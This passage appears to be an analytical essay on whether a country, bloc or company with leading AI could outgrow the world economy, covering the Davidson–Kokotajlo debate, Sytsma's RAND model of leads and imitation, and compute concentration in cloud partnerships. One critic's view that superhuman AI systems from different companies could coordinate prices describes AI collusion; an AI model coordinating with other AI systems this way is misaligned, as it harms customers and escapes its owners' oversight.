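Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so the contest would be between trading blocs. Suppose the United States starts with an output of 1 in the equation above, while the rest of the world forms a trading bloc without it and starts with 3. After thirty years the bloc's output reaches 30 and that of the United States only 1.43, so the American share of world output falls from 25% to under 5%.

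Davidson thinks a leader in AI could gain the majority of world output it would need. He bases this on Forethought's figures, which show Britain's share rising from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the American economy made a similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The same gain would raise China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

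This is a loose comparison. Those four centuries began long before the Industrial Revolution, and a country with 1% of the world economy has much more room to grow than one with 25%. Britain also never came close to having half of the world economy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) likewise compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, but the divergence it describes was between several industrializing countries and the rest of the world.

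A bloc could reach a majority more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. The bloc would lose its majority if Australia left.

A thin majority would also take a huge amount of growth to turn into dominance. In Davidson's equation, if the larger economy starts out r times as large as the smaller one and then grows G-fold, it ends up

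1 + (r − 1) × G

times as large. To produce 99% of world output, a United States that started with 73% would have to grow about 59-fold. The allied bloc, starting with 50.5%, would have to grow nearly 5,000-fold. If physical limits stopped its growth after a hundredfold increase, it would be only about three times as large as the rest of the world.

### Breaking with suppliers

Davidson's second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, so if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more of the best chips.

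Davidson answers that a determined leader might accept the loss. Suppose a complete break in trade cut every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards. Recovering would take about 37 years at today's 3% growth but 19 months if output doubled every year. The leader might not have to carry out the threat, because it could use its strong position to negotiate a trade deal that left it on course to outgrow everyone. It could also reduce trade gradually so that its output never fell.

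The reply relies on everyone losing about equally. If a leader with 60% of world output shrank to a third of its size while the others shrank to half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output. An American break with both ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, could cause losses that uneven. A bloc that included the Netherlands and Taiwan would lose much less, which is one reason the argument is stronger for blocs than for single countries.

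### Copying and foreign factories

Davidson finds the objection about diffusion the most convincing. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States in the 20th century. He thinks OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. Rivals can also train on the answers of any model they can pay to use, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

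Selling AI abroad would be very profitable, because AI provides thinking while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. He expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States even if American companies are far ahead in AI.

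A government could ban these sales, but its AI companies would lose a lot of revenue and perhaps some customers to Chinese competitors. Each sale makes both firms richer, but the buyer's country also learns something about the technology, which the seller has no reason to care about. In principle the American government could make foreign buyers pay for this extra knowledge. Davidson thinks that would take very impressive coordination, and that shutting out other democracies would conflict with American values.

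The United States currently restricts exports of AI chips to China, but the White House also describes technology exports as its way of establishing global dominance. Exports can make the United States richer and more influential while reducing its share of future output. Davidson thinks a real attempt to outgrow others would most likely come from the United States and its allies, if they extended the chip controls to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized a government might also try.

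Kokotajlo was much less worried about copying. In the discussion under the Forethought essay, he argued that German engineers would still work at human speed, so a product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too. They were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind one country with superhuman AI and everyone else without it, while Davidson was picturing China six months behind, with both countries' AI on sale in Europe.

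Their views then moved closer together. Davidson accepted that if AI research sped up as much as it does in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. German companies using the weaker AI might copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, after which everyone would have about equally good AI. If building robots and factories took many more years, the followers could still catch up. Kokotajlo thought the building of robots and factories would overlap with the software progress, and that by then the leader would own more than half the capital that mattered for further growth. He also expected the leader to spend its six months finding ways to slow its rivals down.

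For now, the evidence fits Davidson's picture better. The leading American developers are only weeks apart, and they sell their best models. If two nearly equal companies both want German customers, neither can stop a German firm from using AI to copy American inventions. That would change if the companies merged or stopped selling. Researchers at RAND have used simulations to study how quickly followers have to copy to offset a leader's faster growth.

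### Allies who might be next

The essay's last objection is that outgrowing others sets a bad precedent. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start.

Davidson gives four replies. The bloc's members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology that no smaller faction would share. AI might help them make binding promises not to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

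One reader asked where the government would get the strength to do this. A government can stand up to its richest citizens partly because the rest of the population supports it. If AI made a small elite vastly richer than everyone else, that support might matter little. So Davidson's reply works only if the country stays united during a change that could easily divide it.

### Rich countries and nuclear weapons

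Even a country that outgrew all others might not be able to dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Replying in the discussion under the Forethought essay, Davidson agreed that this was an oversight. He still thought that such a large economic lead would bring a technological one, which would probably let the leader disable its rivals' nuclear forces eventually.

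In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discussed why having twice a rival's output could mean being roughly 30 years ahead in technology, which they thought would be enough for military dominance. That matches the lead Kokotajlo believed a country would have needed in the industrial era.

Treating twice the output as a 30-year lead doesn't fit Russia well, since the United States has had far more than twice Russia's output for a long time. An economy can be larger because it has more people or has saved more, without being decades ahead. The conversion works only if both countries are on the same growth path and the follower can't copy the leader, so it depends on the same doubtful assumption as the rest of the argument.

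### Growing through trade

A contributor to an online forum made a separate argument that a large actor can't outgrow the world through trade. An actor that refuses to trade will fall behind those that do, but trading will make its partners richer too. If both sides gain equally, the actor can't add more output in a year than everyone else put together. Small actors can grow quickly for a while. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year for ten years because the company started with a tiny share of car sales. The "Asian Tigers" slowed down once they were about as rich as other developed economies. The contributor concluded that a large actor's growth rate would end up close to the world's.

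The limit is looser than this suggests. Suppose an actor produces 25 of the world's 100 units of output, and output then grows by 8 units, 4 from that actor and 4 from everyone else combined. The actor's output rises by 16%, while the rest of the world's rises by about 5%. If growth continues to be split equally, the actor can't gain a majority, but its share of world output will keep rising toward half.

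There is also no particular reason to expect an equal split. If the actor captures a fixed fraction of all new output, its share of the world economy moves towards that fraction. Starting from 25%, and after the world economy has grown tenfold, it would have:

- 25% if it captured a quarter of the growth
- 47.5% if it captured half
- 74.5% if it captured four fifths

Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could get such good terms. Its bargaining position would be weak, because its share would shrink towards zero if the other countries traded without it. A deal that kept everyone's share constant would seem natural and fair, and he notes that trade hasn't given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

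A monopoly on advanced AI could get its owner much better terms. In the German example, a single American AI company could charge high prices and keep most of the gains, whereas if several companies competed, most of the gains might go to the German factory owners. One critic thought superhuman AI systems would find ways to coordinate their prices even if different companies owned them. He or she compared them to the Europeans of 1500, who competed with each other but still took most of the benefit from other continents' land and labour. But Europeans took much of it by force, so the comparison is weak evidence of what AI companies could charge.

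Acemoglu and Ventura's *The World Income Distribution* offers a better-developed theory of why trade restrains fast growers. In their model, countries specialize in different goods. When one country builds up capital faster than average, it exports more and the price of its exports falls. Further investment then earns less, so the country's growth slows. This keeps the distribution of income between countries stable even if no technology spreads between them. For example, if an AI leader doubled its exports of AI services and their price halved, it would earn no more from them than before.

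The price effect would protect followers only as long as the leader had to specialize. A country that could use AI and robots to make almost everything at home could invest its output without selling it abroad, so falling export prices would hardly matter. Trade can also widen gaps when firms can split production into stages and move them between countries, because capital may then flow to places that were already more productive.

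### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he finds the possibility "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. It would also have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world has, about $400 trillion, before a rival caught up.

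Since it couldn't buy that much, it would have to build it. Davidson generously supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months left. If these can build a complete copy of themselves every month, the company ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

This calculation leaves almost no margin for error, because eight doublings would give the company only $256 trillion, less than the rest of the world has. If its capital doubled once a year instead, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to pass the rest of the world.

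*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. Damon Binder, a physicist interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, used government input-output tables, which record what an economy uses to make each of its products. From these he estimated how long the economy's machines and buildings would take to produce a second set of themselves if labour cost nothing. His answer was also roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Both estimates assume existing production methods, so they don't rule out much faster growth with new technology.

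Davidson originally thought monthly doubling unlikely because he was considering the period just after AI first matches humans. He later edited the essay to say that he should have considered the period just after the software feedback loop ends. The company's rivals would catch up in AI only after that, and by then the company would have better AI and more experience with robots. He therefore found it more plausible that one company could outgrow the world.

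In the comments under the Forethought essay, Davidson suggested that the most likely version of the scenario involves a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double every month at first, then faster. The acceleration is essential because steady monthly doubling would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the world's capital. Another commenter calculated that in the original nine-month example, the first doubling could take up to about 2.4 months if the pace doubled every three doublings. Davidson thought he would still bet against the company.

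Suppliers could also obstruct a company with superhuman AI. ASML might demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thought the company could get around this by buying ASML, stealing its data or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets on computers without internet access and in its employees' heads, so a company that tried to work without it would lose many months. That delay could ruin the plan, since the company would have only six or nine months.

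### Resources in space

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could still lose its lead once its technology reached physical limits, because its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would have an enormous advantage. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system could keep that share even after everyone else had copied its technology. A country with 60% would increase its share only if arriving first let it claim more than 60% of the resources, and Davidson doesn't know whether arriving first would allow that.

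In a November podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Being early would bring other advantages, such as a choice of scarce orbital slots and more chances to improve space robots. They also discussed how rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites or attacking launch sites. Parrack expected the United States to develop the ability to break nuclear deterrence from space but not use it.

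## A model of when leads grow and when imitation closes them

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether followers would copy a leader's technology fast enough to keep up, but neither had worked out how fast the copying would have to be. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, presents a mathematical model of this. The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries, and AI that can do any job a human can.

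Sytsma says a country has a decisive economic advantage when feedback between AI capability, AI use and investment makes its early lead grow, and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. Even a small lead may qualify if it is steadily growing, but a country ten times as rich as its rival doesn't have this advantage if it is slowly losing ground. Sytsma leaves open whether a country with this advantage could make others obey.

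### Four gaps

The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- technology, meaning how productive each unit of human or AI labour is
- deployment, meaning how much AI labour the economy actually uses
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power that run the AI
- capital, meaning everything else that firms invest in, such as factories

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If Δx is the technology gap, Δz the deployment gap and Δκ the capital gap, the income gap is

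Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investment adjusts immediately, the capital gap equals Δx + Δz, and so does the income gap. A leader with technology 1.5 times as good and an effective workforce twice as large would then be three times as rich. If investment is slow, the same leader would start out about 2.2 times as rich and take roughly ten years to get halfway from there to three.

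With Δh as the hardware gap, the other gaps change over time like this:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
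| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

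A negative λ means the gap shrinks by itself, through imitation and other kinds of catching up. When λ is −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ means the gap compounds. Only λx can be positive, and Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent the software feedback loop, or intelligence explosion.

The "min" is there because a country learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. The "max" slows deployment once the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

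### When use improves the technology

Suppose the head starts have ended, hardware is plentiful and λx is negative, so the follower is gradually copying the leader's technology. The technology gap still widens the deployment gap by ρΔx a year, because better AI is useful in more places. The deployment gap meanwhile shrinks by |λz|Δz a year. The two balance when

Δz = ρΔx / |λz|

A deployment gap of that size adds βρΔx/|λz| a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes |λx|Δx. The lead therefore grows if

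βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, or deployment flywheel. A leader can lose some of its technological advantage to imitators every year and still pull ahead, as long as it learns from using AI faster than they copy.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy as much AI as it would like, and the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. With fast investment, the income gap is then Δx + Δh. Higher income adds μ(Δx + Δh) a year to the hardware gap, and |λh|Δh disappears. These balance when Δh = μΔx/(|λh| − μ). Multiplying by β and comparing the result with imitation, as before, gives

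βμ > λx(λh + μ)

In this hardware-reinvestment loop, income pays for hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. The condition does not depend on τ, the strength of the bottleneck, because the leader already learns only from what its hardware can run.

Sytsma gives example values for several imagined futures. Three of them have no intelligence explosion:

| Case | λx = λz = λh | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
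|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 > 0.04, lead grows | 0.09 > 0.02, lead grows |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, lead grows | 0.01 < 0.015, lead shrinks |
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, lead shrinks | 0.0005 < 0.06, lead shrinks |

With the development flywheel, the lead keeps growing whether hardware is plentiful or scarce, but much more slowly when it is scarce. The logarithm of the lead doubles about once a year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware.

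In the stable-gap case, hardware scarcity determines whether the lead grows or shrinks. With plentiful hardware, a technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of 2.67, which adds 0.53 a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes only 0.15. With scarce hardware, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of 0.5, which adds only 0.10 a year, so the lead shrinks. At these values it takes about 32 years to halve, so the follower would remain behind for a generation even though this case counts as converging in the model. The result is also fairly close, because raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would make the lead grow.

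### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, keeping α fixed and drawing every other parameter at random from its range. Half the runs had fast investment and half had slow investment. The leader's head start, a period when it grows faster for reasons outside the model, lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. This head start is different from the frontier lag.

Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Between 39% and 62% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points every year. Longer head starts and faster investment produced more of these gaps but hardly changed how many runs converged.

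The remaining 28% of runs diverged without getting that far. After 20 years, the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. These runs count as decisive economic advantages because the lead was still growing, but a follower in that position would have plenty of time to respond.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Of the remaining 82, the hardware-reinvestment loop drove 80 and the deployment flywheel alone drove two. In a newsletter post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest runs took about three years.

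The flywheel is rare even though its condition is easy to meet. With the ranges in the table, about 86% of parameter draws with a negative λx satisfy it, but a country that deploys AI that quickly soon runs short of hardware. In the development flywheel case, the hardware gap would settle at only about 22% of the deployment gap, so the bottleneck would appear almost at once. After that, only the reinvestment loop can keep the lead growing.

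### Responding late

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds only once the leader is five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
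|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The apparent result that almost nothing can stop an intelligence explosion once the gap is large depends heavily on how powerful Sytsma assumed the policies to be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which is enough to make it negative in 12% of the positive range. Medium and weak denial do so in 8% and 4%. These percentages are close to the success rates of 11.5%, 6.2% and 3.0%, so a policy assumed to be twice as powerful would probably have worked about twice as often.

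Sytsma's conclusion that the timing of a response matters more than its strength is only partly convincing. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early, roughly double its success rate at a fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about equally well at all the early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it worked far more often than weak denial.

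It is also unclear who could carry out the denial. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have to control something the leader can't do without, as ASML does with chip-making machines. In the simulations, the policy costs the follower nothing and the leader doesn't retaliate.

### What the ranges assume

The shares of runs depend on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma made every value between −0.30 and 0.50 equally likely, and 62.5% of that range is positive. Whenever λx is positive, the lead must grow, because nothing else in the model can narrow the technology gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were therefore bound to diverge.

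The published totals allow a rough separation of the two groups:

| Technology gap | Expected runs | Converged | Reached a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds itself (λx above 0) | 2,500 | 0 | 1,942 (78%) |
| Shrinks by itself (λx below 0) | 1,500 | about 840 (56%) | 82 (about 5%) |

Readers can weight these rows by their own beliefs. Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance, and accepts the other ranges, would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time. Roughly two fifths of those cases would involve no intelligence explosion. Most of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap contain an assumption that many economists would consider exceptional, though the newsletter post cites the share of such runs when it says that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions".

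Uniform ranges are a reasonable way to explore a model when nobody knows the right values. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* counts a situation as deeply uncertain when, for example, experts don't know or can't agree on the probability distributions of important variables. Runs over these ranges can show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but not how likely the outcomes are. Sytsma warns that the results aren't forecasts.

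The upper limit of λx has a more technical problem. Sytsma started from software that doubles in efficiency every six months and assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for overall technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. This comes to about 0.5 a year. But this 0.5 is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the gap to get the gap's growth. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. From that point, adding 0.5 a year for five years makes it 33 times as good. If the gap instead grows continuously at a yearly rate of 0.5 times its current size, the leader's technology becomes nearly 200,000 times as good over the same period.

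The head starts can also be very large. At the top of the ranges, a two-year head start adds 2 to the technology gap and 2 to the deployment gap. With fast investment, that makes the leader about 55 times as rich before any feedback takes effect.

Other choices probably make leads too weak. In the middle of the ranges for μ and λh, a country that stayed a hundred times as rich as its rival would end up with less than three times as much hardware. If both spent the same fraction of their income on hardware, the richer country should have about a hundred times as much. Sytsma lets ordinary capital catch up fully with income, but doesn't let hardware do so. If hardware did, μ would equal −λh, and when hardware was scarce the lead would grow for any β above zero. The 80 runs may therefore considerably understate the reinvestment loop.

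"Scarce" also has an unusual meaning here, because hardware limits the leader only when its deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage over China in compute at about nine to one, which is a hardware gap of 2.2. Unless the deployment gap is larger than that, American hardware counts as plentiful in the model, even if every American developer is short of chips.

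### Followers that can overtake

The model's parameters stay the same for 20 years, however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and some that grow forever in the model would level off at a very large size.

The follower can't overtake the leader in the model either. Every run begins with the leader level or ahead in everything, and each gap can only reinforce the others, so the follower can at most catch up. In reality, Anthropic overtook OpenAI within months, and countries can presumably overtake each other too.

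*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, describes a more realistic follower, which starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the follower gets ahead, that knowledge stops helping it. Sytsma's model combines the follower's own research and imitation in a single number, λx, so it can't show what happens if a government blocks one of them.

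The paper also distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A leader that reached the follower's current position six months ago might lose its lead after a two-month pause, because copying is faster than discovering.

The blocs in Sytsma's model barely trade, and the model has no third country that could sell to both or join the weaker side. It also leaves out falling export prices, which restrain fast-growing countries in Acemoglu and Ventura's theory. These omissions make it hard to apply the results to the United States and China, which both sell AI to the rest of the world.

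### The loops in practice

The two conditions for divergence don't depend on the ranges. Even if catching up gets easier as gaps widen, they still determine whether a small lead will start to grow. So the argument that AI leads must fade because technology leaks is incomplete. The leaks also have to be fast enough to outweigh what the leader gains from using AI and from reinvesting the income. There is only a little evidence so far on how large those gains are.

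Some companies learn from deployment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system that logs millions of conversations with users, selects useful examples and trains the next version of the model on them. But the system is meant to make chatbots more engaging and easier to steer, which may do little to advance a country's general technology. Korinek and Vipra doubted that user data was the main source of better models. The average β in the simulations is 0.5, and no one has shown that the real value is close to that.

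Reinvestment has better theoretical support. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a single economy in which using AI produces data that lets machines take over more tasks. Output can become infinite in a finite time if the economy can also accumulate capital, but growth remains finite if the stock of capital is fixed. That fits the RAND simulations, in which learning from use rarely achieved much without investment in hardware. The model also makes Sytsma's assumption that AI can replace all labour look less restrictive, because people and machines can begin as complements, with machines gradually taking over the work. But because it includes only one economy, it can't show whether a leader would extend its lead over a follower.

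Hardware also helps research directly, but Sytsma leaves this out to keep the model simple. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, so imitation has probably made up for much of the difference. But imitation can't make up for having fewer AI workers. If both countries spent the same amount of compute on research, and that amount was half of China's total, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for deployment as China.

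China is betting that the loop can work for a country that starts behind. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, its strategy is to put cheaper, specialised AI into its main industries and gain productivity early, which could then help pay for better models and infrastructure. Sytsma's simulations never give the follower a head start in deployment, but the equations allow it. With the stable gap values and plentiful hardware on both sides, if one country's technology is 20% better but the other deploys enough AI to make its effective workforce a third larger, the second country will eventually lead in technology as well.

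## Partnerships, acquisitions and control of computing power

In Sytsma's hardware-reinvestment loop, a leader spends its income on chips, which increase its lead. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best models, can't do this alone. Cloud companies own virtually all of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Power could therefore be gathering among the developers, the chip owners, or both.

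### Owners and users of compute

The biggest owners of AI computing power are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, largely in chips it designed itself.

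Chip use is harder to estimate than ownership because Google and Meta also need chips for work such as advertising, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers. The last column below shows its estimates divided by 16 million, roughly the number of H100-equivalents running worldwide at the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
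|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total if new chips take three months to start running, or about half if they take six. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too close to rank with confidence. Smaller developers, open-weight models and older uses such as recommending videos probably accounted for much of the rest.

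The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is likely to rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year, while the world total triples. Their joint share passes 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Growth that fast can't last unless the world spends far more on chips and data centres, and it already spends close to $1 trillion a year. The two companies compete fiercely, so even a combined 80% share wouldn't make either one dominant.

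Competition for chips has pushed up their price. Epoch AI estimated in May that the hourly cost of renting chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. AI has been getting cheaper, so a start-up that trains its own models may have to pay more for chips while charging less for the use of those models.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

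H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an index of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, here about 3.3. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 0.34, equivalent to about 2.9 equal-sized firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market with an index above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

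Measured concentration in AI depends heavily on what counts as the market. If the five developers in the table are the whole market, their shares of compute give an index of 0.22, equivalent to about 4.5 equal firms. If the market is all AI compute in use, and everyone else is small, the index is only 0.03, or about 30 equal firms. The narrow definition is more useful for assessing a decisive advantage, since a company with a mediocre model that uses most of its chips to recommend videos isn't much of a rival. For ownership of the chips, the index is roughly 0.12, or about eight equal firms.

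Shares of revenue are the more usual basis, but the two leading companies' figures aren't comparable. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as its own revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such payments for its models.

The index also treats every firm as independent. A cloud company can own part of a developer, supply its chips and see its finances without changing the index.

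### What the partnerships contain

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition enforcement agencies, ordered five companies to hand over documents about their partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate deals with Anthropic. By then Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

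Much of this money returned to the investors. In 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. If those services cost Amazon $2.5 billion to provide, Amazon in effect paid $2.5 billion for $4 billion of shares. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and found that one cloud company saw little risk in it, because it could use the servers itself or rent them to someone else if its partner ran out of money.

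The cloud companies got more than shares and customers. The terms varied, but they included:

- a share of the developer's revenue
- the right to sell the developer's models and build them into other products
- access to some of the developer's intellectual property, finances and customer figures
- a say in some decisions, or early notice of them

At least one developer couldn't release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The developers got cheaper compute, access to business customers and input into chip design.

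The partnerships have since become less exclusive. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only cloud provider, but 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, reports that they revised their agreement in April to let OpenAI offer its models on other platforms. OpenAI had already announced a partnership with Amazon in February. Amazon has now completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

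These deals have also become very large. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, added up the minimum payments listed in an amended version of the filing. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver computing capacity, even if Anthropic doesn't use it. The total, $276.2 billion, is about four years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter.

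Other published totals are larger because they include more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases. Parekh's total of $750 billion, based on a draft of the filing, included up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation.

These commitments could make Anthropic very dependent on its suppliers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Zinner (2026) adds in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that some suppliers are also shareholders and lenders. If demand fell sharply, Anthropic might have to renegotiate with companies that supply it, own part of it and compete with it.

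So far demand has risen quickly. Zinner notes that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. The cloud companies have also come to depend on AI developers. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was up to 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

### Mergers, hires and loans

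Mergers between leading developers have been rare. The largest recent merger involving a leading developer combined Elon Musk's xAI with his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. SpaceX had no competing models, so the number of leading developers stayed the same. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI as the only major specialist developer that had owned most of its compute, and SpaceX now rents much of that compute to rivals. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

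Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table would raise the Herfindahl index from 0.22 to 0.24 without anyone buying a company. SpaceX has been adding chips to Colossus 2, so it hasn't given up on its own models. Still, a developer that can earn more by renting out its chips than by using them may stop building frontier models.

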